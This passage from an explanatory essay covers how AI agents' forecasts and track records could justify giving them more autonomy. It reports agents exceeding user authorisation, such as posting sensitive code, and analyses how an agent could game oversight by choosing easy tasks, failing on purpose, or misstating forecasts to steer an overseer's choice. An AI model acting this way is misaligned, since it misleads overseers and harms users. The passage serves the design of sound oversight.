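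In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) studied what might help. Their agents had to find and run published scientific models, for example to estimate the distances to galaxies or predict how RNA molecules fold. The researchers varied the information in the instructions, the time limit, the underlying model, the use of written reasoning and the wording of requests to verify the answer. In half of these configurations, the agent had to state the score it expected.

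On average the agents expected better scores than they got. Written reasoning made almost no difference to this error. More information reduced it, and a full recipe for the task reduced it most. Prompting the agents to verify their answers had little effect, because in about three-quarters of runs they checked only the format, however strongly the prompt was worded. Giving them a tool that scored their current answer reduced the error sharply.

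An agent that can look up its score hardly needs to predict it, so that last result is weak evidence about foresight. It is still useful in practice, because a company that wants better forecasts from its server agent would probably gain more by giving the agent good documentation and a test copy of the database than by telling it to be careful.

### Can developers train foresight?

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model to make outputs that earned more reward more likely. To train forecasts, a developer can base part of the reward on a proper scoring rule, such as one minus the Brier score. An agent that succeeds at a type of task 30% of the time then scores 0.79 on average if it forecasts 30%, but 0.43 if it forecasts 90%. Over many attempts, training should move the forecast towards 30% without anyone telling the model its true success rate.

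In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara applied this method to small Qwen2.5 models (7 and 14 billion parameters). In the main live experiment, the 7-billion-parameter agent played a text game set in a household. It attempted each task six times, and the training compared each attempt with the average of the six. After 120 rounds, calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the agent completed its tasks as well as before.

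The choice of scoring rule seemed to matter little. In a separate experiment on recorded runs from a shopping simulation, six rewards for forecasting gave AUROC values between 0.82 and 0.88, compared with 0.56 for training on the task alone. One of the six was the absolute difference between forecast and result, which is not a proper scoring rule. But AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so it cannot show whether the probabilities are calibrated.

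The rewards in the live experiment were not quite proper either. One of them added a bonus of 0.4q(1 − q) for a forecast q, to keep the agent away from 0% and 100%. Under that reward, an agent that believes its chance is p does best to report

q = (p + 0.2) / 1.4,

so a belief of 90% becomes a report of about 79%. This may be a reasonable price for stable training, but an overseer would need to know about it before interpreting the numbers in a log.

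The trained agent could predict from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail. It was much worse at distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task, with only some early signs of this ability in a second game. A high overall AUROC doesn't show that an agent can do both, because an agent that can only identify hard tasks will still rank most failures below most successes.

Recognising hard tasks would help the server agent distinguish a risky database migration from a routine timeout change, but a table of past success rates by type of change might provide much of the same information. The table could not show that a particular attempt at a routine change had gone wrong, perhaps because the agent edited a file on the wrong server, and training helped least with detecting such failures. The experiment also used small models, simple games and a single training run for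 each live reward, so it is weak evidence about what training could do for a frontier agent.

### Having another system make the forecast

Instead of changing the agent, the overseer could train a separate predictor. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) built one at the software company Salesforce and described it in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*. It takes the probabilities that the agent's model assigned to each piece of text it wrote during a run and computes 48 features from them, such as how confidence changed between steps and how unstable it was within a step. A simple linear model then turns the features into a probability of success. Zhang and colleagues chose a simple model because labelled runs are expensive, and it gave steadier results than neural networks when both had 100 to 400 training examples.

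On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the better version of the calibrator reduced the calibration error of the agents' self-stated confidence from 0.454 to 0.102 and raised AUROC from 0.593 to 0.706. On Humanity's Last Exam, calibration error fell from 0.656 to 0.031, but AUROC rose only from 0.614 to 0.644. That drop in calibration error is less impressive than it looks, because always forecasting the average success rate would achieve about the same calibration.

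The calibrator needs the model's token probabilities, which not every provider supplies. It also reads the whole run, so it produces its estimate only after the agent has acted. That could help an overseer decide which completed changes to inspect, but it would be too late to stop the connection change from breaking billing. If the company promoted the agent based on the calibrator's forecasts, the promotion should end when someone removes the calibrator or replaces the underlying model.

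Other external monitors have scored higher. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) cites one that reached an AUROC of 0.941 on telecom customer-service tasks and 0.799 on software tasks, again from complete runs. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) warns that a monitor may achieve such a score by picking up on how hard the issue is or how capable the model is, without detecting whether the particular run went well. It recommends also comparing good and bad runs on the same issue.

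Even an accurate warning that an agent will fail may be hard to use. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) estimates that perfect failure prediction would raise success rates by at most 4 to 8 percentage points, because interrupting an agent can make it fail a task it would otherwise have completed. Someone overseeing a server might still value the warning, since stopping a bad change can prevent damage even if the task remains undone.

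### When success hides an unauthorised action

A forecast of task success covers only the success criteria, so it can be correct even when the agent exceeds its authority. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, a study from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and UNC-Chapel Hill, measured how often agents go beyond what a user has authorised. The researchers developed 44 documented cases into 286 tasks, each specifying the user's request, the criteria for completion and the actions outside the agent's authority. In one example, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and allows it to consult a forum. The agent posts sensitive code there under the user's account, then reports the correct fix.

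The researchers ran GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 at two levels of reasoning effort in three software frameworks, 6,864 runs in total. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of them. The rate ranged from 10.5% for one configuration of GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one of GLM 5.3. Overall, it was almost the same at high reasoning effort (19.1%) as at low effort (19.3%).

The agents completed 6,327 of the runs, or 92%, and overstepped in 1,209 of those. Across the 24 configurations, completion rates did not correlate with overstepping rates. An agent that predicted a 100% chance of completion for every run it would complete and 0% for every other would have a Brier score of zero, the best possible. Its forecasts would still not distinguish the 1,209 completed runs with an unauthorised action from the 5,118 without one. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a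 similar pattern in simulated office work, where several models completed most tasks but differed sharply in how often they made changes outside their authority.

The tasks behind the 19.2% figure are based on known incidents, each puts some pressure on the agent, and the researchers deliberately left the forbidden actions technically possible, so the figure does not estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary use. But the researchers counted only the forbidden actions they had listed in advance, so they may have missed others.

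Agents that consulted the user before completing the task overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that did not. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for model, framework, reasoning effort and type of work. This does not prove that asking caused the lower rate, but it suggests that a good record should not discourage an agent from asking questions.

To catch this kind of failure, the server agent's log would need a separate forecast, such as a 2% chance that the agent will change a setting the request doesn't cover. The overseer would have to define what the request covers and use independent monitoring to check whether the agent went beyond it. Otherwise, an agent that thinks a forum post is part of its job will sincerely predict that it will stay within its authority.

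### Can agents predict side effects?

*MongoBench* (Chen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) is one of the most direct tests of how well models predict the results of their actions. Models were given a small collection of records and a query for MongoDB, a widely used database, and had to predict which records the query would match. An agent relies on the same knowledge when it deletes records. Each of the 300 items combined three or four rules that are easy to misread. For instance, a search for values "greater than null" matches nothing, although it looks like a search for every record that has a value. The correct answers came from running the queries on a real database server.

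GPT-5.5 identified exactly the right records for 92.1% of the queries, Claude Opus 4.8 for 85.1%, DeepSeek's reasoning model for 72.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro for 70.1%. GPT, Claude and Gemini had written the queries, 100 each, and gave wrong answers for 10%, 11% and 31% of their own, so they sometimes wrote a valid query without knowing what it would do.

When GPT-5.5 was wrong, it usually predicted that a query would match more records than it did, which would cause a false alarm before a deletion. Claude more often missed records that the query did match, so a deletion would have removed records it hadn't predicted. A list of the relevant rules raised Gemini's accuracy to 95.3%. Letting the models run the query first brought GPT and Claude to 100%, but Gemini reached only 92.1%. In 28% of items, Gemini never ran a query that passed the researchers' check against the one in the question.

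These queries were designed to be confusing, so an agent doing ordinary database work should make fewer mistakes. The models also gave no probabilities with their answers, so the test cannot show whether they would have assigned lower probabilities to the doubtful ones.

*Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) examined agents that imagine the result of each possible action before choosing one. It tested three open models in a household game, on 1,590 decisions for which the best action could be calculated. Showing a model the true next result of each option raised the share of correct choices by 8 to 11 percentage points. The model's own predictions changed that share by at most 1.2 points. The smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, predicted success for 86% of the actions that failed.

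Over whole games, imagining results raised the success rate of a larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, from 81.3% to 90.3%, even though only 32% of the target objects it imagined were really there. Notes that only reminded the agent of what it had already seen produced two-thirds of the gain. Chen and Chen conclude that the predictions helped mainly by restating what the agent believed. A company's server agent might therefore work better when it has to write forecasts, but this would not be evidence that the forecasts are accurate.

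An ordinary command can also have effects that are visible only in the programs it calls. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes 11 tasks in which a routine step, such as cleaning up temporary files, also destroyed something else. None of the four coding agents tested reliably prevented the damage. In *Shall We Approve?* (2026), Wu, Chen and colleagues found that an automated approver did much less harm when it used a model's predictions of a command's effects. With those predictions, it still blocked 61.8% of harmless commands, compared with 1.0% when it could observe the effects in an isolated copy.

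The server agent's log would depend most on forecasts of side effects, which no published study seems to have tested. Such a study would ask an agent, before each change, for the probability of specific side effects, and score the answers against what happened. Until one exists, a company would have to collect this evidence itself by running its agent in shadow mode or on a test copy of its systems. The test copy would be better for rare faults, because the company could make changes there that a careful person would refuse to approve.

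## How long and how good must a record be before an agent is given more freedom?

How much evidence a company needs depends on the cost of a failure and the cost of checking for one. Suppose an engineer spends $5 worth of time reviewing each change the server agent proposes, and a failed change costs $50,000 in lost orders and repairs. If review catches every failure, dropping it saves money only when fewer than 1 in 10,000 proposed changes would fail, since $5 is 1/10,000 of $50,000.

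Reviewers miss some failures, which raises the failure rate below which review costs more than it saves. Testers in Anthropic's experiment caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If the engineer does no better, each $5 review prevents 13.6% of the expected loss, and dropping review saves money at any failure rate below about 1 in 1,360. This is a stronger argument for better review than for more autonomy, because failures at that rate would still cost the company an average of about $37 per change.

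The company can also reduce the loss from each failure. If it can automatically undo a bad change before the loss passes $500, the threshold rises to 1 failure in 100 changes, again assuming that review would catch every failure.

### How many clean changes would be enough?

Suppose the agent fails independently on each change with probability p. Its chance of making n changes without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

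(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n clean changes, the overseer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, meaning that an agent with a higher rate would produce such a record less than 5% of the time.

The server agent needs about 30,000 changes without a failure to show that it fails less than once in 10,000 changes, which takes 600 days at 50 changes a day. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 changes. With the automatic undo, the agent needs only 300 changes without a failure, or six days' work. Reducing the harm from failures will therefore often justify autonomy much sooner than waiting for a longer record.

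*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) uses the exact version of this formula to examine a rule that promotes an agent after ten clean approvals. Such a record can't rule out a failure rate as high as 25.9%. It also measures how often the agent fails under review, but promotion removes the reviewer. The server agent's overseer could partly correct for this by counting a refused proposal as a failure if it would have caused damage.

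The 95% standard is a cautious choice, and an overseer who cared only about average cost could accept a shorter record. If every failure rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely at the start, the expected rate after n clean changes would be 1/(n + 2), which reaches 1 in 10,000 after 9,998 changes. The 95% standard requires about 20,000 more clean changes to protect the company against an agent that has only been lucky.

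A company that can't tolerate even one failure needs a much longer record. At 50 changes a day, an agent that fails once in 10,000 changes has an 84% chance of failing at least once in a year. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* recommends deciding how much failure is acceptable over a period, then working backwards to the required failure rate. To keep the chance of any failure in a year to 5%, the server agent would need a failure rate of about 1 in 360,000, and over a million clean changes to demonstrate it. The record must also be longer if the overseer tests many classes of action. If the overseer tests 20 classes and accepts a 5% chance of error on each, one mistaken promotion is likely even if the agent deserves none. Reducing the chance of error to 0.25% per class doubles the record needed for each.

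In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

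Littlewood and Strigini had made a more general argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They showed that if observers start with no useful knowledge of a program's reliability, then after a period without failures there is only about an even chance that the next period of the same length will also be free of them. By this reasoning, after 30,000 clean changes the server agent would have about a 50% chance of making another 30,000 without a failure. The target for the most critical aircraft systems was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, or over 100,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that neither testing nor the other evidence then available could establish reliability anywhere near that level.

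A company can run many copies of an agent at once, so 30,000 changes may be easier to collect than 275 million miles. But the agent keeps changing. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) treats a record as evidence only about the model version, prompts and surrounding software that produced it. Over 600 days the server agent might go through several models, and its record would have to start again with each. The guide also recommends calculating, before giving an agent more autonomy for an action, whether there are enough trials to reveal an unacceptable failure rate. If there are too few, the agent can't earn that autonomy from its own record, even if every attempt has gone well. This will be true of many high-stakes actions, because agents rarely perform them.

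### Small samples and repeated checks

A success rate means little without the number of attempts. An agent that succeeds 9 times out of 10 has the same rate as one that succeeds 90 times out of 100, but the 95% confidence interval is 56% to nearly 100% for the first and 82% to 95% for the second. An agent with a true success rate of 60% would still get at least 9 out of 10 in about one of every 22 sets of 10 attempts, but it would almost never get at least 90 out of 100.

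It also matters when the overseer looks at the record. By the exact formula, 59 clean changes are enough to rule out a 5% failure rate with 95% confidence, provided that the overseer decides beforehand which 59 changes to count. Suppose the overseer instead restarts the count after each failure and promotes the agent whenever it reaches 59. An agent that fails 5% of the time will eventually get there, after an average of

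(1 − 0.95⁵⁹) / (0.05 × 0.95⁵⁹) ≈ 390 changes.

At 50 changes a day, that is about eight days. The agent hasn't improved in that time, but it has had many chances to be lucky.

Sequential tests solve this problem by keeping a running total that includes every failure. One way to build such a test is as an imaginary bet. The overseer starts with $1 and bets that the agent fails less than 5% of the time, with a rate of 1% in mind. Each success multiplies the money by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.042. Each failure multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. If the agent's failure rate is exactly 5%, the average multiplier is

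0.95 × (0.99/0.95) + 0.05 × (0.01/0.05) = 1.

The bet is fair if the agent fails exactly 5% of the time, and the overseer loses money on average if it fails more often. By Ville's inequality, someone who starts a fair game with $1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching $20. The overseer can therefore check the total after every change and promote the agent when the total reaches $20. An agent that fails 5% of the time or more has at most a 5% chance of being promoted this way.

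Statisticians call the running total an e-process. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) contrasts it with the p-value, which requires a sample size chosen in advance. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses e-processes for audits where the auditor picks new cases based on earlier results.

Being able to check at any time makes the test only somewhat longer. In this example, the agent needs 73 clean changes instead of 59, and each failure raises the requirement by 39 successes. For the 1-in-10,000 threshold, a similar bet designed for a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 needs about 33,000 clean changes instead of 30,000. The result covers only the period of the test, so the overseer should run a separate test after promotion to detect any decline.

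### How correlated failures shrink a record

The rule of three assumes that each change is independent evidence, but runs of the same model often fail for the same reason. If the server agent doesn't know that billing shares the order database, it will make the same mistake in every change where that matters. A month with little billing activity could hide the problem in hundreds of changes.

If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of ρ, the average of n outcomes is only as precise as the average of

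n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 1,000 runs of one model with a correlation of 0.05, this comes to 1,000/50.95, or about 20. Adding more runs would barely help, because the result can never exceed 1/ρ, which is also 20. If the overseer treats 1,000 clean runs as 20 independent ones, they rule out only failure rates above about 14%, instead of 0.3%.

That conversion is rough because the formula describes the precision of an average, not the chance of missing a rare event. The correlation of 0.05 is only an illustration. A company could estimate its own correlation by checking whether the agent's failures cluster in certain systems or weeks, but it can't do this with a record that has no failures.

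Varied evidence is the best remedy. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes promotion policies that may require several sources of evidence and tests under stress and in unfamiliar conditions. These policies would also exclude evidence that has expired or doesn't apply to the new permissions. For the server agent, 200 changes made over a period that included a month-end billing run and a failed disk would probably be better evidence than 2,000 timeout adjustments made on quiet mornings. Adding agents built on other models may help less than expected. The three models that Kaddour and colleagues tested usually made the same predictions, and most of those were wrong.

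### What calibrated forecasts add

An overseer who has only a count of failures must judge a whole class of changes by its average failure rate. With forecasts, the overseer can apply the cost threshold to each change. If the agent's forecasts are calibrated, a person can use selective approval, reviewing the changes with a risk above 1 in 10,000 and letting the agent make the others alone.

*Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) gives a procedure for choosing which AI answers to release without review. The organisation sets the highest acceptable error rate among released answers and the highest acceptable chance of picking a rule that exceeds it. It runs a pilot in which it assigns different cut-offs to tasks at random, so that experts don't have to evaluate every task under every rule. It then uses the experts' evaluations to test all the candidate rules together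 and, among those that pass, picks the one expected to release the most answers. The evaluations must cover answers that the rule would release, because the agent's overall error rate includes doubtful answers that a person would still check.

*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) combines selective approval with sequential testing. A language model answers each question five times, and the share of answers that agree measures its confidence. The method runs a separate e-process for each of 15 confidence cut-offs, counting only errors in answers the cut-off would let through.

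In the earlier hypothetical example, all 80 of the server agent's confident changes worked, while half of its 20 doubtful ones failed. Selective approval would let the agent make changes like the 80 without review, cutting reviews by four-fifths. But 80 changes without a failure rule out only a failure rate above about 4% in the confident group, so the agent still needs a long record. Confirming that a forecast risk of "1 in 10,000" is not too low takes about 30,000 such forecasts without a failure.

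Forecasts are more helpful for showing that an agent deserves less autonomy. If an agent gives each of 100 independent changes a 99% chance of working and five fail, the overseer has strong evidence of overconfidence, because a calibrated agent would have five or more failures in only about one in 300 such records. The overseer can learn this from ordinary failures, without waiting for one that costs $50,000.

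### Published rules for promotion and demotion

Recent guidance on AI agents favours relaxing approval requirements as an agent demonstrates its reliability, instead of fixing its autonomy in advance. Most of this guidance does not specify how much evidence is enough, but several more detailed proposals give rules.

One example is Weber and Taneja's Digital Apprentice. Sato's *Progressive Trust (PT) for Agentic AI Governance Systems* (2026) proposes an internet standard for scoring agents' behaviour over many sessions. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that individuals can submit and that has no official standing. *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026), published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has four levels named after jobs, from Intern to Principal. Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Focus on Governance and Assurance for Agentic AI* (2026) reports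 that the Alliance announced in April that it had acquired the framework. The Alliance has since built it into its wider guidance in *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026).

In *Soei*, Khan and Kumar K S (2026) propose five levels of autonomy for coding agents, based on a study at Intel. Amazon Web Services describes a four-level design in *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*.

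| Proposal | Evidence for promotion | Demotion | Use of agent's forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weber and Taneja | Fewer corrections than three review periods earlier, and a rate below a set limit; a quality check if one is available | Automatic if corrections or unfamiliar inputs pass a limit | None |
| Sato | At least 20 sessions, with five scores above their thresholds, none of them falling, and no serious negative event in the last 30 days | Automatic in minor cases, otherwise by a person | Compares confidence with whether policy permitted the action |
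| Cloud Security Alliance | Two to eight weeks at the previous level; accuracy above 95% for Senior and 99% for Principal; no critical incidents | Automatic after a significant incident at the top level | None |
| Khan and Kumar K S | Independent checks of the agent's claims, with stricter requirements at higher levels | Automatic when a measure passes its limit | None |
| AWS | A high combined score throughout a window of 50 actions | Immediate if safety falls below a minimum | Compares confidence with past accuracy |

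Weber and Taneja, Sato, and the Cloud Security Alliance all require a person to authorise promotion. All five proposals let the system make at least some demotions by itself. It makes economic sense for demotion to be easier than promotion, because wrongly demoting the server agent for 1,000 changes costs the company $5,000 in extra reviews, a tenth of the cost of one failure. The company should therefore be willing to demote the agent on fairly weak evidence, even though it will sometimes demote a reliable agent by mistake. An agent that fails only once in 10,000 changes still has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in any 1,000. To stop an agent from moving back and forth between levels, AWS requires a score five points higher to enter a level than to stay in it.

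Sato's rule for demotion seems partly backwards. An operator can automate a reduction in authority only if the system classes it as "advisory". More urgent reductions, such as those that follow a policy violation, always wait for a person's approval.

The minimum records are far too short where failures would do serious harm. Even if all 20 sessions in Sato's minimum went perfectly, a failure rate of 14% would still be possible. After fifty clean actions, a rate of about 6% is still possible, yet the top level of AWS's design gives an agent full access with only an audit afterwards. The Cloud Security Alliance sets a minimum time but no minimum number of actions, so an agent that made 20 recommendations in four weeks and had them all accepted would meet its 95% standard. An agent whose recommendations merit acceptance only 90% of the time has a 12% chance of getting all 20 accepted.

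Weber and Taneja let the organisation set the length of the review period and the limit on corrections. Their formula requires the correction rate to be lower than it was three periods earlier, so an agent that never needs correction can't qualify for promotion.

Khan and Kumar K S are the only ones to compare their proposed targets with measurements from real work. They examined 45 sessions in which one developer used a coding agent. They estimate that no independent check followed the agent's last edit in 23.4% of the exchanges in which it edited code. Of the 322 tasks that the agent marked as complete after editing code for them, only 42% had a check in between. They propose requiring at least 95% before agents can run sessions that build on one another's work. But their prototype detects only whether a check ran, so an agent could currently meet the target by running tests that its code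 fails.

Measures based on human approval should likewise be compared with results. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends against giving an agent more freedom when people approve more of its proposals unchanged but also undo more of them later. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system that runs scientific workflows, still requires approval for every workflow submission and for riskier changes to files. Its developers would remove that requirement for a class of actions only with evidence that the agent can perform them reliably without human correction.

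Only Sato and AWS use the agent's stated confidence, and neither scores forecasts of an action's specific effects. Sato's self-assessment score rises when a confident agent proposes an action that the policy permits, regardless of the action's results. If the server agent were 97% confident in its connection change and the policy allowed the change, its score would improve even though billing failed. Sato also gives the same credit for 80% confidence as for 99%, so an agent has no reason to distinguish between them.

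AWS compares an agent's confidence with whether its tasks succeeded and doubles the penalty for overconfident failures, but it doesn't publish the formula. If it doubled the Brier score whenever a task failed, an agent that estimated a 90% chance of success would get its best expected score by reporting about 82%.

### Is a score the wrong basis for trust?

Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, argues that good overall performance should never authorise an action that fails a safety check. The paper objects to rules that add up several measures, because strength on one can make up for a dangerous weakness on another. *AGTP-TRUST* (2026), another Internet-Draft, models its trust scores on credit ratings and would let credit bureaus provide them, so it seems open to this objection.

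Zabolotnii's alternative is a "runtime assurance contract", a set of checks that an agent must pass before each consequential action. They include whether the action is within the agent's authority, whether the information behind it is current, whether the records are complete, and whether a qualified reviewer is available if needed. If any check fails or its result is unknown, the agent can't take the action, however good its record. Low confidence can reduce the agent's autonomy, but the agent must still pass every check when confidence is high.

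Zabolotnii tested the idea on 174 constructed cases in which a coding agent wanted to write to a file. Half contained a fault, such as a hidden password or a path that led outside the permitted folder. A scoring rule from a software vendor's example gave three warning signs weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, and blocked an action when the total reached 0.6. One warning sign alone could not reach 0.6, and the rule let through 80 of the 87 faulty cases. The mandatory checks let through seven, and none after Zabolotnii improved the checks using the same cases.

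But a scoring rule with better settings made the same decisions as the mandatory checks. Zabolotnii proves that the two methods always agree when each warning is either on or off and the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight. Any one warning is then enough to block the action, so a good result elsewhere can't make up for it. The objection is therefore to letting measures offset one another, which a scoring rule can avoid. AWS already treats safety as a separate minimum, and Sato requires all five scores to pass and forbids changing authority automatically based only on their combined value.

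In a second test, another company's AI model wrote 124 new cases without seeing how the checks worked. Neither the mandatory checks nor the well-tuned score can block a fault that no check detects, and each let through 35 of the 79 faulty cases. Some of these were harmless or outside what Zabolotnii had designed the checks to catch, but 16 of the remaining 62 faults still got through.

The best reply to the objection is that a record of results can reveal dangers that the designers of the mandatory checks didn't anticipate. If no check covers whether other applications use the order database, the server agent will pass every check and still break billing. Its log would then show a failed forecast about side effects, and the company could add the missing check. But the company would learn of the gap only after the damage, so the record can't replace the checks either.

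The two approaches are fairly easy to combine, because one of Zabolotnii's checks is whether the agent is eligible for the task, which can depend on its calibration. A good record could qualify the server agent to change connection limits without approval, but a missing backup would still stop it from making a particular change.

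## Can an agent get good scores without being trustworthy?

An untrustworthy agent can earn a good prediction score even if its log is accurate and complete. It can pick tasks whose results are easy to predict, or make the results predictable through its own actions. When it advises an overseer, it can also misdescribe an option that nobody then tries, so no result contradicts the description. Proper scoring rules don't prevent this, because they reward honest forecasts of given events but don't control who chooses the events.

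### Easy tasks and trivial forecasts

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, considers keeping each agent's history in a ledger that nobody can alter. It warns that an agent could still inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks.

Adding easy forecasts can greatly improve an average score. If the server agent honestly forecasts 100 database migrations, each with a 70% chance of success, its expected Brier score is 0.21. Adding 900 restarts of idle servers, each with a 99% chance, improves the average to about 0.03. The agent could get a similar improvement by adding forecasts that nobody needs, such as a 99% chance that a new timeout won't affect the payroll system. It could also raise the connection cap from 50 to 80 in thirty steps and log thirty successes.

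Comparing the agent with a baseline for each type of change deals with the idle servers, but the agent can still choose among changes of the same type. Suppose database changes succeed 90% of the time on average, and the agent takes only those it correctly judges 99% likely to succeed. Its expected Brier score is 0.0099, while the baseline forecast of 90% scores 0.018 on the same changes. The agent's skill score is therefore 45%, compared with 11% for the earlier agent B, which took every change it was given. The agent can tell easy changes from hard ones, but its record contains no evidence about how it would handle the hard ones.

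Tomašev and colleagues suggest replacing the single reputation score with separate credentials for particular skills, or measuring how an agent works, including how clearly it explains its reasoning. Separate credentials would stop an agent's record on restarts from counting towards its reputation for migrations. Measuring reasoning seems weaker because, as they note, a model's written thoughts do not always match its internal state. They also expect a valuable reputation to give agents a powerful incentive to be reliable, but it would give them an equally powerful incentive to turn down difficult work.

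A more direct remedy is for the overseer to assign tasks at random from the queue and write the forecast questions. The agent could still decline tasks, but the overseer could see in the log which ones it declined and how often. Deducting points for declining would be a mistake, since stopping to ask is sometimes the right thing to do.

### Making the result predictable

An agent that forecasts honestly has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), where p is the true probability. The proof that honest forecasting gives the best (lowest) expected score treats p as fixed. But an agent that acts can change p, and the expected score is lowest when p is close to 0 or 1.

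The table compares three things the server agent might do. The dull change is a small timeout adjustment that will almost certainly work. In the deliberate failure, the agent enters a setting the database is sure to reject and forecasts a 0% chance of success.

| Action | Chance of success | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score | One point for success, minus Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
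| Useful change | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Dull change | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.056 | 0.98 |
| Deliberate failure | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent gets its best score under both scoring rules (lower is better) by failing on purpose, even though every forecast in the table is true. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, notes that any strictly proper rule that treats every outcome alike gives a better expected score when the outcome is more certain, so switching to another such rule won't help.

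The agent doesn't have to intend any of this. Hudson lists several ways a model could come to influence what it predicts, even if nobody trained it to. One is selection among models. If a company tries ten agents and promotes the one with the best Brier score, it may be picking the one that tends to make routine changes that are easy to predict.

The last column shows a partial remedy, in which the agent earns one point for each success and loses its Brier score. If it believes the chance of success is p and reports q, it expects

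p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)².

Higher scores are better here. The agent still does best to report q = p, because the point for success doesn't depend on its forecast. It also scores higher by making success more likely, so it has no incentive to fail deliberately. A smaller bonus may not be enough. With b points for each success, an honest attempt has an expected score of p(b − 1 + p), while an agent that predicts failure and then fails on purpose scores 0. If a hard task has a 10% chance of success, the agent does better by failing on purpose whenever the bonus is below 0.9.

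The dull change still earns more than the useful one, 0.98 to 0.49. To fix this, the overseer has to judge every action against the same goal, such as fast order pages. If the timeout adjustment has only a 1% chance of achieving that, it earns 0.0001. But the agent might then speed up the pages by dropping slow requests, so the overseer would also need to subtract something for lost orders, and the reward works only as well as the overseer's list of what matters. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) cites earlier work by Shi and colleagues on "principal-aligned" scoring rules, which give experts who can affect the result a reason to take only helpful actions.

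### When the agent advises and the overseer chooses

At the lower autonomy levels, the agent proposes changes and a person decides. The agent's forecasts then affect which action the person takes, and only the forecasts for that action can be settled. *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (Othman and Sandholm, 2010) shows why scoring only those forecasts fails.

Their example can be adapted to the server agent. Suppose the agent believes that raising the connection cap has a 50% chance of fixing the slow pages, and that restarting the application every night has a 25% chance. If it says so, the overseer raises the cap, and the agent expects a Brier score of 0.25. If it instead claims that raising the cap has only a 20% chance, the overseer chooses the restart. The agent's 25% forecast for the restart is honest, so it expects a better (lower) score of 0.1875. Nobody finds out that the 20%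 was false, because nobody raises the cap. The lie also improves the agent's expected logarithmic score, from 0.69 to 0.56.

Othman and Sandholm proved that when a single expert gives the forecasts and the overseer always takes the option that looks best, no scoring rule that treats actions and outcomes alike can prevent this. The prediction log has this problem because it includes a forecast for leaving the settings alone. If the overseer approves the change, that forecast will not be settled, so the agent can lower it to make the change look better.

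Hudson gives an example with higher stakes. A hospital gives extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death is above 70%, and this care reduces their risk from 90% to 20%. If the forecast is 90%, the hospital gives the care and the forecast turns out far too high. If the forecast is 20%, the hospital withholds the care and the forecast turns out far too low. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, which leads the hospital to withhold the care and has an expected Brier score of 0.13. The forecaster can still gain by misleading the hospital if it asks for separate forecasts with and without the extra care. If the forecaster claims that the care would raise the risk above 90%, the hospital withholds it. The forecaster's honest 90% for ordinary care then has an expected score of 0.09, which is better than the 0.16 it could expect if the hospital had given the care.

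Adding more forecasters doesn't help by itself. Chen and colleagues describe a market in which a company chooses between investing in solar and wind power, and each expert earns points for improving on the previous forecast. The current forecast gives solar a two-thirds chance of profit and wind two-fifths. The last expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only one-third. If the expert corrects only the solar forecast, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns zero because the wind forecast hasn't improved. If the expert also falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and the expert can expect to earn 2/9 of a point for the solar correction.

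### Choosing at random

Chen and colleagues show that the overseer can restore the incentive for honesty by choosing at random, with some chance of taking every option. The overseer then divides the score by the probability of the option taken. If the overseer raises the cap with 99% probability and chooses the restart with 1%, a Brier score for the restart counts 100 times as much as usual. Each option's weight exactly offsets its chance of being tried, so the agent's expected total is the sum of its Brier scores for all the options:

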